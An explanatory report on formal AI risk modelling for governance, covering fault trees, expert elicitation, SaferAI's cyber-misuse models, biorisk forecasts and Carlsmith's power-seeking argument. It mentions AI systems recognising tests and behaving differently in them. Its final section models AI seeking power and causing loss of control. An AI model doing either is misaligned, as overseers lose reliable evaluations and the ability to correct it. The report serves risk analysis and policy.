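# Using formal AI risk models in governance: regulators, developers and international bodies

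## What a formal AI risk model is and why governments and developers might use one

A formal AI risk model is an explicit account of how an artificial intelligence (AI) system could lead to harm. It sets out the steps between the system and the harm, assigns a probability or size to each, and combines them into an estimate that other people can inspect and recompute. Engineers developed the practice for nuclear plants and spacecraft, where it is called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). It has only recently been applied to AI, mostly to "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose systems from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models focus on large harms: cyberattacks on infrastructure, help with biological weapons, or loss of control, where AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can readily correct them.

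Developers, regulators and international bodies might all want such a model. Developers decide whether to train or release a system and which safeguards to add. Regulators decide what to demand of developers and whether to believe what developers report. International bodies try to give governments a common account of the evidence. For example, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the panel that advised on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026).

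Laws and voluntary commitments already call for developers to assess AI risks, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on what the state of the art is. Companies are still making release decisions without agreed methods. A company that releases a system accepts some level of risk, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) observes, even if nobody there has written the level down.

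### Risk as a set of scenarios

Much of this work starts from three questions that Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, put at the base of any risk analysis. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it happens, what are the consequences? One answer to all three is a triplet ⟨s, p, x⟩, where s is a scenario, p its probability and x the damage. The risk is the whole list of them:

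R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

A hospital is worried about ransomware, software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a criminal group will target its staff this year, using AI to write messages that ask for passwords. If the group tries, there is a 20% chance that somebody hands over a password. If somebody does, there is a 30% chance that the security team doesn't notice the intruder until it is too late. These figures are invented, but this kind of attack is real. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to run an extortion campaign against 17 organisations in one month.

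| Scenario | Probability this year | Loss | Chance of at least this loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No campaign, or nobody gives up a password | 90% | none | 100% |
| Password stolen, intruder caught early | 7% | $100,000 | 10% |
| Password stolen, intruder missed | 3% | $2 million | 3% |

Kaplan and Garrick call the right-hand column, plotted against the loss, a risk curve. They prefer it to the common formula "probability times consequence", which they find misleading. Here the formula gives an expected loss of $67,000 a year (7% of $100,000 plus 3% of $2 million). A hospital that lost exactly $67,000 every year would have the same expected loss and could budget for it, whereas the hospital in the table has to be ready to pay $2 million. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, likewise calls the expected value insufficient for a decision maker who gives extra weight to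 the extremes.

No list of scenarios is complete. Critics of an early nuclear safety study said they worried about the scenarios nobody had thought of, rather than the ones listed. Kaplan and Garrick accept this point and add an "other" category to the list, with its own probability. Nothing in that category has happened yet (otherwise it would be listed separately), so experience puts some limit on how likely it can be. They also reply that every alternative course of action has unlisted scenarios. Both answers are fair, but the appeal to experience is weaker for AI than for an old technology. AI systems keep changing, so a few years without a given kind of accident are only weak evidence that it is unlikely.

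### Three ways to write the scenarios down

An event tree starts from an initiating event and branches forward. In the hospital example, the initiating event is the criminals' campaign, and the branches are "password stolen, yes or no" and "intruder missed, yes or no". Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of its outcome. The bottom row of the table shows one such result, 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03.

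A fault tree starts from the harm and works back to its causes. Here the top event is "criminals lock the hospital's files", and an AND gate below it joins three conditions that must all hold: the criminals run a campaign, they obtain a password, and the hospital misses the intruder. The stolen password can have its own OR gate, since the criminals might get it through an email or through a phone call in a cloned voice. If the email works 15% of the time and the call 6%, independently, at least one works about 20% of the time (1 − 0.85 × 0.94). The diagram shows the smallest combinations of events sufficient to cause the harm, which engineers call minimal cut sets. Both combinations here include the missed intruder, so better monitoring hinders both routes, while an email filter hinders only one.

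A Bayesian network is a graph in which each variable is a node and arrows show which variables influence which. Suppose that half of the campaigns come from groups with a highly capable AI system. Those groups get a password 30% of the time and escape notice 40% of the time, compared with 10% and 20% for the other groups. The averages are still 20% and 30%, but getting a password and escaping notice tend to occur together, so the probability of a locked hospital is 3.5% instead of 3%. An event tree would give the same result if its last branch used the correct figure of 35% for escaping notice, but someone who estimates each step separately will probably write 30%. The network also updates its probabilities as evidence comes in. Once the hospital learns that a password is gone, the probability that it faces a group with the more capable AI rises from 50% to 75%.

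The probability tables behind a network, however, can grow exponentially as it becomes more complex. A standard network also cannot contain loops, which makes it awkward for modelling attackers and defenders who keep adapting to each other. Jackson and colleagues report both limits in the workshop paper. They also report no consensus on which form of model suits which AI risk. Fault trees are hard to apply to a modern neural network because, as Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, such a network, unlike a power grid, does not divide into parts with known failure rates. The hospital tree avoids some of this problem by treating the AI system as a single component and breaking down only the events around it.

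### Where the numbers come from

Incident records and tests can supply some of the probabilities. For the rest, modellers use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining and combining experts' estimates. In the Delphi method, for example, experts give estimates anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends formal protocols, training experts to give probabilities that match how often events occur, and panels diverse enough for individual biases to average out.

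An expert who gives a 20% probability to something that has never happened is reporting a degree of belief. Kaplan and Garrick define this degree of belief by comparing it to a blindfolded draw from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. The expert is as confident that the event will happen as they would be of drawing a coupon numbered 200 or lower.

Experts usually give ranges, so the model needs a way to combine them. Suppose the hospital's panel puts the chance of a campaign between 30% and 70%, of a stolen password between 5% and 40%, and of a missed intruder between 10% and 60%. Multiplying the three lowest figures gives 0.15% and multiplying the three highest gives 17%. That range is nearly useless, because all three values are unlikely to be at the same extreme. A Monte Carlo simulation draws one value from each range at random, multiplies them, records the result and repeats this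 thousands of times. The results show how often the answer lands near 1%, near 3% or above 10%. Touzet and colleagues list the technique among the remedies for scarce data, which slightly overstates its value, because it carries the experts' uncertainty through to the result but adds no information about hospitals. It can also mislead if the draws are independent and the real quantities are not. According to the workshop paper, most current AI risk models assume independence. The number of pairs that might be related rises from ten with five parameters to 45 with ten.

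### Why a test score is not a risk

AI systems are already measured extensively, mostly by benchmarks, which are standardised tests of what a system can do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies and governments rely partly on the scores for highly consequential decisions about releases.

Kaplan and Garrick distinguished hazard from risk long before such tests existed. The ocean is a hazard, meaning a source of danger, but the risk of crossing it is large in a rowboat and small in a liner. An AI system's ability to write deceptive messages is also a hazard. A higher score on a test of that ability might justify raising the hospital's 20% figure to 40%, which would double the probability of the worst outcome from 3% to 6%. That increase is the uplift, the part of the risk that is due to the AI. But the score doesn't measure how many criminal groups are active, how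 well the security team watches the network or what a locked hospital costs. If no groups were active, a doubled score would add no risk. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not as its output.

Evaluation scores need care even when they are only inputs to a risk model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI systems increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says the link from evaluation results to real-world harm is still difficult to establish. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) surveys 210 benchmarks and finds only 36 that distinguish between levels of severity, 14 of them with a principled reason for the distinction. Scores also leave out how often each kind of request occurs in real use. Two systems may refuse the same share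 of harmful requests in a test, but if one fails on requests that users send every hour and the other on requests that almost nobody sends, the first will fail orders of magnitude more often in use.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Developers' published safety policies, known as frontier safety frameworks, mostly rest on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards regardless of the expected harm. Microsoft's framework, for instance, sets one at the point where a system gives "meaningful uplift" to a low- to medium-skilled attacker. A risk threshold instead limits the probability of a given amount of harm over a given time. American aviation guidance, for example, sets a limit of one in a billion per flight hour for failures that would prevent safe flight and landing. An AI risk threshold, in the form Koessler and colleagues suggest, would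 cap how many percentage points a system may add to the likelihood of criminals causing a stated amount of economic damage.

Jackson and colleagues surveyed the cyber thresholds in these frameworks and found few explicit probabilities and many undefined qualifiers such as "meaningful" and "significant". Some policies do contain numbers. Magic, a developer of AI coding systems, set one trigger at a tenfold fall in the cost of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. xAI defined catastrophic misuse as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neither is a full risk threshold, and xAI's definition gives the size of the harm but not its probability.

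A system can cross a capability threshold without crossing a risk threshold. If hospitals everywhere replaced passwords with physical keys, the risk from deceptive messages would fall, but a capability threshold for writing them would stay the same. One advantage of capability thresholds is that a developer can check them by testing its own system, without estimating how many criminals there are or what they want. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They advise companies to use risk thresholds to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and to rely mainly on the capability thresholds day to day.

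### Four jobs for a model

The simplest use of a formal risk model is to compare risks. If a cyber scenario and a biological one are both measured in expected deaths or dollars lost per year, a developer or regulator can see whether effort is going to the risks with the most expected harm. The comparison has to be in absolute terms because, as Koessler and colleagues note, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

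A model can also rank safeguards. Suppose staff training would cut the chance of a stolen password from 20% to 15%, and better monitoring would cut the chance of a missed intruder from 30% to 15%. In the simple event tree, training lowers the probability of the worst outcome from 3% to 2.25%, and monitoring lowers it to 1.5%. Monitoring removes twice as much risk, so it is the better purchase unless it costs more than twice as much. Paté-Cornell considers ranking safeguards by cost-effectiveness one of the main practical benefits of quantifying risk.

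The same arithmetic can test whether a risk is within a limit. If a regulator had capped the probability of the worst outcome at 2% a year, the hospital would exceed the limit now and with training alone, but would meet it with monitoring. With a Monte Carlo result, the regulator could instead calculate the share of runs that exceed the limit.

A formal risk model can also locate the source of a disagreement. This use gets the least attention, but it may be the most useful while data are poor. For example, two experts might put the hospital's risk at 1% and 9%. When asked about each step, they agree on the campaign and the password and differ only on the chance that the security team would miss the intruder, which one puts at 10% and the other at 90%. A staged attack on the hospital's network could help to show which estimate is closer. For an international body whose members distrust one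 another's conclusions, locating the disagreement might matter more than any final figure.

### The case for numbers and the case against

The case for quantification rests mainly on the problems with assessments that lack it. Paté-Cornell argues that verbal assessments tend to mix facts with their writers' preferences, give no rational basis for comparing risks, and overlook the ways in which one failure makes another more likely. Wisakanto and colleagues complain that current AI assessments often leave critical assumptions undocumented, so nobody can tell how widely a safety claim applies or when it has stopped being true. With a formal model, critics can find each assumption, change it and see how the results change. Two teams that use the same units can compare results, and later incidents or experiments can show which estimates were wrong. Drawing the pathway to harm exposes gaps in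 the evidence even before anyone estimates a number. Kaplan and Garrick do not accept scarce data as a reason to avoid quantification, because they hold that when data are insufficient there is nothing else one can do but use probability.

One objection to numerical risk estimates is that they can suggest more precision than they have. A figure such as 3% looks like a measurement even when it was calculated from three people's guesses. Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantification, warn of a bias towards numerical indicators whose accuracy is questionable. Because of this imprecision, Wisakanto and colleagues use bands an order of magnitude wide. People disagree about whether such estimates are good enough for policy, and companies with a product to release have a reason to exploit the uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues expect that a binding limit would tempt them to produce low estimates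 with a "veneer of plausibility". The other objection is that numbers narrow the debate. Deaths and financial losses are easier to count than discrimination or disinformation, and a rule that counts only direct harms would leave out workers whom AI displaces. A numerical limit also favours an ethical outlook that gives more weight to outcomes and general welfare than to procedures and individual liberties. For example, a better or lower estimate would not answer a patient who objects that nobody asked for consent to the hospital's 3% risk, because the objection is about procedure.

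## How test results are turned into estimates of harm from misuse

The hospital example used invented probabilities. A real estimate needs probabilities based on evidence, and for AI systems the most plentiful evidence is benchmark scores. SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, has made one of the first systematic attempts to estimate harm from those scores. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

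### Four factors

The method treats the expected harm from one kind of attack as a product:

expected annual harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per success

Suppose that 50 criminal groups attack small companies with ransomware. Each group makes four attempts a year, one attempt in ten succeeds, and each success costs the victim $2 million. (These figures are invented.) The expected harm is 50 × 4 × 0.10 × $2 million, or $40 million a year. If AI raises each of the first three factors by half, 75 groups make six attempts each with a 15% success rate, and the expected harm rises to $135 million a year. The total more than triples because the three increases multiply together (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 is about 3.4). A developer who assessed each increase separately might well find each one tolerable.

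Murray and colleagues use the factors to separate different kinds of uplift. Volume uplift is the increase in the number of attacks, here from 200 to 450 a year, a factor of 2.25. Efficacy uplift is the increase in the probability of success, here by a factor of 1.5. Volume uplift gives a company more attacks to deal with even if its defences work as well as before, whereas efficacy uplift means that its defences stop a smaller share of them. AI might also let attackers take on larger and better-defended victims, which the team calls target uplift and has no simple formula for.

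### The world without AI

The modellers begin by choosing risk scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a method of attack. They classify attackers on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which runs from OC1 (hobbyists) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states). The categories in Murray and colleagues' methodology paper allow 560 combinations. The modellers dropped unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists breaking into well-guarded defence networks, along with near-duplicates and scenarios where they expected AI to make little difference. They favoured attacks that have been common in the past, and ended up with nine scenarios.

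For each scenario, the team then splits the probability of success into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK. This public catalogue lists 14 tactics, which are objectives such as getting into a network or moving between machines, and the techniques that serve each tactic. The model includes a tactic only if the attack would fail without it. The team combines techniques with AND and OR gates, as in a fault tree, and uses a CHOICE gate when an attacker can try only one of several routes. For example, a thief might smuggle data out through hidden network traffic or on an insider's USB stick, but using one route could expose the other.

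Modellers have to judge how finely to split an attack into steps. Narrow questions are easier to answer than broad ones, and easier to match to a test. But experts who estimate small steps may each imagine a different way of carrying them out, and Murray and colleagues warn that the combined result might then describe an attack that couldn't happen. A list of attack routes also leaves out any that nobody thought of, which an expert can allow for when judging more broadly whether a state's hackers will get in.

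Next, the team estimates every factor for a world in which attackers have no useful AI. The figures come from police forces, government agencies, security companies and press reports, and a specialist reviews each model. Much of this data is two or three years old, which is partly an advantage for a baseline without AI, because AI was much less useful to attackers then. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, one of the benchmarks the team uses. However, ransom payments and criminal methods change from year to year. Success rates are especially hard to find because attackers seldom publicise their failures and many victims don't disclose attacks.

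The team also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers. It falsified three of the twelve probabilities given to one specialist to assess, and wrote false reasoning to support them. He objected to all three. More modellers should copy this test, but it involved only one person and three errors, and planted errors may be easier to spot than real mistakes.

### From a score to a probability

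Murray and colleagues use benchmarks as risk indicators. Trials in which people attempt a task with and without AI would give more direct evidence of uplift, but they are expensive, and their results go out of date when a better system appears. From more than 20 cyber benchmarks, the team chose two that the best systems had not yet mastered. Cybench has 40 "capture the flag" tasks, which are security puzzles from human competitions, and ranks them by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay outsiders to find them. Neither benchmark tests the ability to manipulate people, which many attacks depend on.

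No dataset links Cybench scores to a criminal's chance of success, so experts have to estimate the link. The modellers pick a task and ask experts what value a given factor in the model would take if attackers had full access to an AI system and this was the hardest task it could solve reliably, meaning more than nine times out of ten. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), applied this method to one benchmark and one factor. The ransomware model has ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert makes 50 estimates.

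The experts follow the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a version of the Delphi method. Working alone, each expert first answers every question with a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. Experienced forecasters then lead a discussion of the experts' reasons, and afterwards each expert revises their figures alone. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. The work takes weeks, so this panel covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. AI systems playing the part of experts made the estimates for the other eight.

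Finally, the modellers fit a probability distribution to each expert's answers. For quantities such as attempts per year, they use one with the mean

μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where a and b are the lowest and highest possible values and m is the most likely. If an expert's most likely value is four attempts a year and the range runs from two to 12, the mean is (2 + 16 + 12)/6 = 5. Multiplying everybody's best guesses would therefore tend to understate the expected harm, because ranges like this one stretch further upwards than downwards.

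Each run of the Monte Carlo simulation then picks an expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's distributions. Using one expert per run affects the result. Suppose one expert estimates that there are 50 groups with a 10% success rate, and another estimates 100 groups with a 20% success rate. If each group makes four attempts a year and each success causes $2 million in harm, their estimates are $40 million and $160 million a year, which average $100 million. If the simulation instead picked an expert separately for each factor, the average would fall to $90 million, and half of the runs would use a combination that neither expert had estimated.

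### What the independence assumption does

If an attack has three independent steps, each of which succeeds half the time, all three succeed with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. If the steps are fully dependent, because any group skilled enough for one is skilled enough for the others, the probability is 0.5. A modeller who estimates each step correctly but wrongly assumes the steps are independent would therefore report a quarter of the true probability.

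Murray and colleagues avoid much of this problem by asking for the probability of each step given that the previous one succeeded. In the fully dependent case, the correct answers are 0.5, 1 and 1, which multiply to the correct total of 0.5. But this method is exact only if success at the previous step means that all earlier steps succeeded too. The team allows the order of steps in the model to differ from the order in the attack, and in that case the calculation is an approximation. The experts also have to keep the condition in mind through dozens of questions. If they slip into estimating how often a step works in general, they reintroduce the assumption that the steps are independent.

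Assuming independence understates the risk from a chain of steps, so it can't be defended as the cautious choice. It overstates the risk when there are alternative routes. For example, if two routes each have a 0.5 probability of success, an OR gate that treats them as independent gives a 0.75 probability that at least one succeeds. If the same defence either stops both routes or stops neither, the true probability is only 0.5.

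The four main factors also depend on one another. More criminals will presumably try an attack that works more often, but Murray and colleagues do not model how the success rate affects the number of actors. If a 15% success rate attracted another 25 groups in the invented example, the expected harm would be $180 million instead of $135 million. However, victims who are losing that much will buy better security, and the nine models hold defences constant. It isn't obvious which effect is larger. Statistical tools can link the factors, but they need extra parameters, which experts would also have to estimate.

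### What the nine models found

Murray and colleagues compare the baseline with two levels of AI ability: the best performance on the two benchmarks as of October 2025, and a hypothetical system that solves every task in both.

| Scenario | Attacker | Expected harm with the best AI of October 2025, compared with no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing and email fraud | OC1 | higher (largest increase) |
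| Data theft and extortion with bought passwords | OC2 | higher |
| Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | OC2 | higher |
| Flooding a target's services with traffic | OC3 | higher |
| Ransomware against a small company | OC3 | higher |
| Ransomware against a large company | OC3 | lower |
| Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | OC4 | higher |
| Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | OC4 | higher |
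| Espionage | OC5 | lower |

Seven of the nine scenarios showed an increase partly because the team had already excluded scenarios where it expected little uplift, so the result may not hold for cybercrime in general. The large increase for phishing is plausible, since AI can write personal messages and collect information about their recipients. But the two benchmarks are less relevant to phishing than to any other scenario, so the estimate probably depends more on the estimators' general impression of what AI can do than on benchmark scores.

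The two decreases are odd. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers and sometimes mislead them, but an intelligence service can stop using a tool that doesn't help. The decreases also have a statistical explanation, which is that some baseline ranges were wide and lopsided, and the simulated experts often replaced them with narrow, symmetric ones. In the earlier example, narrowing the range from 2–12 to 3–5 lowers the mean from 5 to 4, although the best guess is still 4. If the same thing happened to all four factors, the expected harm would fall by 59% even if nobody believed that AI had made attackers less effective. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this effect, and I would put little weight on either decrease.

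The team uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among its contributors, to measure how much each factor contributes to the changes. When a model only multiplies its factors together, each factor's share is the logarithm of its own increase divided by the logarithm of the total increase. If the number of actors doubled and the success rate rose by half, the harm would triple, and the actors would account for ln 2 / ln 3, or 63%, of the change. No factor dominated across the nine scenarios, though attempts per actor was never the largest. The evidence on target uplift was mixed. The ransomware models gave no clear evidence that AI would shift attackers to large companies, but in the infrastructure models more attackers targeted large sites once AI could solve every benchmark task.

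Anyone who wants to use such a model can learn at least as much from the disagreement among the nine human experts as from their averages. The experts differed far more about quantities, such as the number of actors, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability cannot exceed one. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty.

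The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their view was further from the group's, as they might if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation between distance and width ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38, so a narrow range doesn't mean the same thing from every expert.

When the team combined the panel's answers, the mean harm was above the 75th percentile of the distribution, which indicates that a few very high values pulled it up. If eight experts put the harm at $40 million and a ninth at $1 billion, the mean is $147 million, although none of them gave an estimate near that figure. A regulator would learn more from all nine estimates. The simulated experts' estimates for the same scenario were much lower than the panel's, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using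 their exact numbers for decisions, and recommend using the models to make comparisons and to find where experts disagree.

### Other quantities to estimate

Besides the probability of each step in an attack, one can estimate the resources it takes. Murray and colleagues describe a method by Rodriguez and colleagues, who drew on more than 12,000 real incidents. Rodriguez and colleagues look for bottlenecks, which they define as steps that take at least 10% of an attack's total resources, and measure how much AI reduces the resources each one needs. Uplift is easier to understand this way, since a step that took a month and now takes a day has plainly become easier. The estimates are harder to combine into a total, because money, time and skill have to be converted into a common unit and a reduction in resources doesn't translate directly into a number of victims.

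Jackson and colleagues organise their Bayesian network around a threshold. The final node could be low, medium, high or intolerable, and the network would give each state a probability. Their sample threshold is crossed when AI changes attackers' methods so much that defenders cannot keep up, or when it causes a rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape. They break the threshold down into areas such as phishing, and then into measurable variables. Their illustrative phishing network includes nodes for how well AI writes and how well email filters work, and ends with whether an employee opens a malicious email.

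Including defences in an estimate can reverse its conclusion. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on links in AI-automated phishing messages, compared with 12% for traditional ones. In the same experiment, an AI system detected 97.25% of phishing messages without a false alarm. Suppose a company's old filter stops 80% of phishing messages (an invented figure). With traditional messages, 20% × 12% = 2.4% of attempts end in a click. AI-written messages raise this to 10.8%. If the company then replaces its old filter with the AI one, the figure drops to about 1.5%, lower than before attackers had AI. This calculation assumes that messages that get past the filter are no more convincing than the rest. This is the independence assumption again, and it may well be wrong.

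The design can also combine expert opinion with data by treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations. For example, an expert's estimate of a 20% click rate might count as ten observations, two of them clicks. If a trial then records 16 clicks in 40 attempts, the updated estimate is (2 + 16)/(10 + 40) = 36%. If the expert were less confident, the original estimate would count as fewer observations, and the data would move it further.

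A completed network of this kind could also trace a crossed threshold back to its most likely causes, as the hospital's network did with a stolen password. SaferAI's networks contain enough information to calculate the chance of a complete attack, but not the chance of one step given another. However, SaferAI's models include numbers, while Jackson and colleagues have built only illustrative networks. Jackson and colleagues found no standard method for turning evaluation results into probabilities. SaferAI uses expert panels to do this.

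### Asking for the total directly

Forecasters can also estimate the final outcome directly, without estimating each step. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely it is that people will cause an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 in 2028. They then asked how the answer would change if language models reached certain levels of ability, and if developers or governments adopted various safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, calls it the largest ever on expert views of how such models might enable the use of bioweapons.

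The median expert put the baseline risk of an event with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% on the condition that AI reached several capabilities, one of which was matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The extra 1.2 percentage points amount to at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year. Because the question specified both the capabilities and the size of the harm, the answer is already close to the form of a risk threshold. But it is unclear from the 1.5% figure whether the experts were thinking of more attackers, more competent attackers or deadlier pathogens.

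*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates harm using a simple model that combines historical cases, expert estimates and the frequency of comparable events. The model assumes that AI raises the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the report equates to 12,000 additional expected deaths and about $100 billion in damage. These figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 divided by the 0.85-percentage-point increase in probability) and a value of roughly $8 million per life. Readers who disagree with either number can substitute their own.

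The increases are similar, fivefold in the forecasts and nearly sevenfold in the model. This is weak confirmation at best, because the model covers only lone attackers, the assumed AI abilities differ, and both results rely on expert judgement.

### Many narrow questions or one broad one

In a public exchange about SaferAI's nine models, a critic argued that direct questions would work better for cybercrime too. SaferAI could describe an AI system to specialists in detail and ask them to estimate the yearly damage. They could then use everything known about the system instead of two benchmark scores. They could also allow for effects that the product of four factors leaves out: profitable attacks attract more attackers, defenders respond, the easiest targets run out, and governments might intervene if losses grew large enough. The critic thought that multiplying component estimates is useful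 in nuclear engineering but adds little for cybercrime.

SaferAI's researchers replied that their panel members had found narrow questions easier to reason about, and that older research on elicitation also supports breaking a question down. They worried that experts who estimate a total may each have a different scenario in mind. A total also doesn't show where the risk comes from, so it gives little help in choosing between safeguards. But they conceded that they did not know whether better answers to narrow questions produce a better total when multiplied together, and agreed that the static structure was probably the models' biggest drawback.

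The critic gave little weight to agreement on narrow questions, because experts who agree about every factor but not about the total must disagree about the model itself. A modeller who asks only about the factors will never discover this. SaferAI replied that experts may disagree about a total merely because they interpret the question differently. That can happen, but I think the critic has the stronger argument, since going through a model step by step can locate a disagreement only if the experts accept the steps. The critic's case for the accuracy of direct estimates is weaker. An expert who can use all the relevant information may still use it badly, and nobody can inspect how they used it.

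Asking the same people both kinds of question would help. If a panel's estimates for each factor multiply to $135 million but its members expect $300 million when asked directly, either the model leaves out something they consider important or they have not thought through what their estimates imply. Discussion could establish which. SaferAI's researchers would like to use direct estimates to calibrate their detailed ones in this way, but they have not yet had the time or the money to pay the specialists. They also have not compared the nine models' outputs with recorded losses, so it is unknown whether the answers to either kind of question accurately predict the damage from AI-assisted cybercrime.

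## How arguments about loss of control are turned into models for comparing policies

Models of a permanent loss of control over AI start from written arguments, because nobody has data on such an event comparable to the police records and ransom payments that SaferAI could use. Jackson and colleagues find these arguments hard to use for ranking safeguards or weighing policies, partly because experts dispute the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers. One early attempt to make such arguments usable, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), used fault trees to show how AI might seize control and where people could intervene. Two later projects, MTAIR and AMTAIR, work from an argument Joseph Carlsmith wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

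### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimates the probability that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning roughly an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. The argument concerns "APS" systems, which are advanced (they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion), planning (they make and carry out plans) and strategically aware (they accurately represent what power over people would let them do). Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

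| By 2070 | Probability | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
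| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note gives no new figures for the premises, so calculations still have to use those from 2021. He treats these as tentative, and using low and high values for each premise gives a total between about 1% and about 40%.

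Carlsmith also warns that a chain of premises like this can mislead. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so give the later ones too low a probability. They may also hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so that every extra premise lowers the final probability. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false, and he would add a percentage point or two for that. As a partial check, he condensed the argument into three premises (65%, 35% and 20%) and again got about 5%, though he admits that he was used to thinking in six premises by then.

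Carlsmith asks what has to happen for a catastrophe to occur. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects to this framing, and the reviewer would rather ask what has to happen for a catastrophe to be extremely unlikely. The choice of question can greatly change the risk estimate. Someone who believes that six things must all go right, and gives each a 90% chance, arrives at a 47% risk (1 − 0.9⁶). People using either framing may feel that their estimate at every step is moderate.

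### A model that other people can change

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) maps the main hypotheses and disagreements in this debate and how they connect. The project extended an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, using published work and conversations with experts, and built software that accepts probability estimates. Readers can use such a map to trace a disagreement about premise 5 to a more basic one, such as how quickly AI will improve and how much time that leaves for correcting mistakes.

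The same project then put Carlsmith's argument online with a slider for each premise, as *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes. Visitors can enter their own figures, inspect the diagram behind the calculation and download the model to alter it. They can also give weight to considerations outside the chain of premises, such as the poor record of past predictions about technology. The model includes estimates from the reviewers Open Philanthropy asked to assess Carlsmith's report, with a median risk of 9.15%. It has no result for a few reviewers who were reluctant to accept the six steps, so it cannot show how far they disagree with the rest.

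To represent the spread of opinion, the MTAIR team fits a probability distribution to the reviewers' answers on each premise and runs a Monte Carlo simulation. In one plot, half of the simulated experts put the risk below 1%, while the median among the real experts is 9.15%. The gap probably arises because the simulation draws the six answers independently. A single low draw gives a simulated expert a low total, whereas a real expert who is worried about one premise is probably worried about the others too. The MTAIR team acknowledges that the answers are probably related but does not include this in its model. SaferAI's simulation avoids the problem by taking all the answers in a run from the same expert.

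The median can also mislead by making greater uncertainty look like lower risk. When the team starts from Carlsmith's figures and widens the uncertainty around each, the median risk falls from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changes. The team calls the apparent drop in risk an illusion, because a decision based on expected harm depends on the mean. If the model instead lists what must go right to avoid catastrophe, the same uncertainty makes catastrophe look more likely. Officials who receive only a median should therefore ask for the mean as well.

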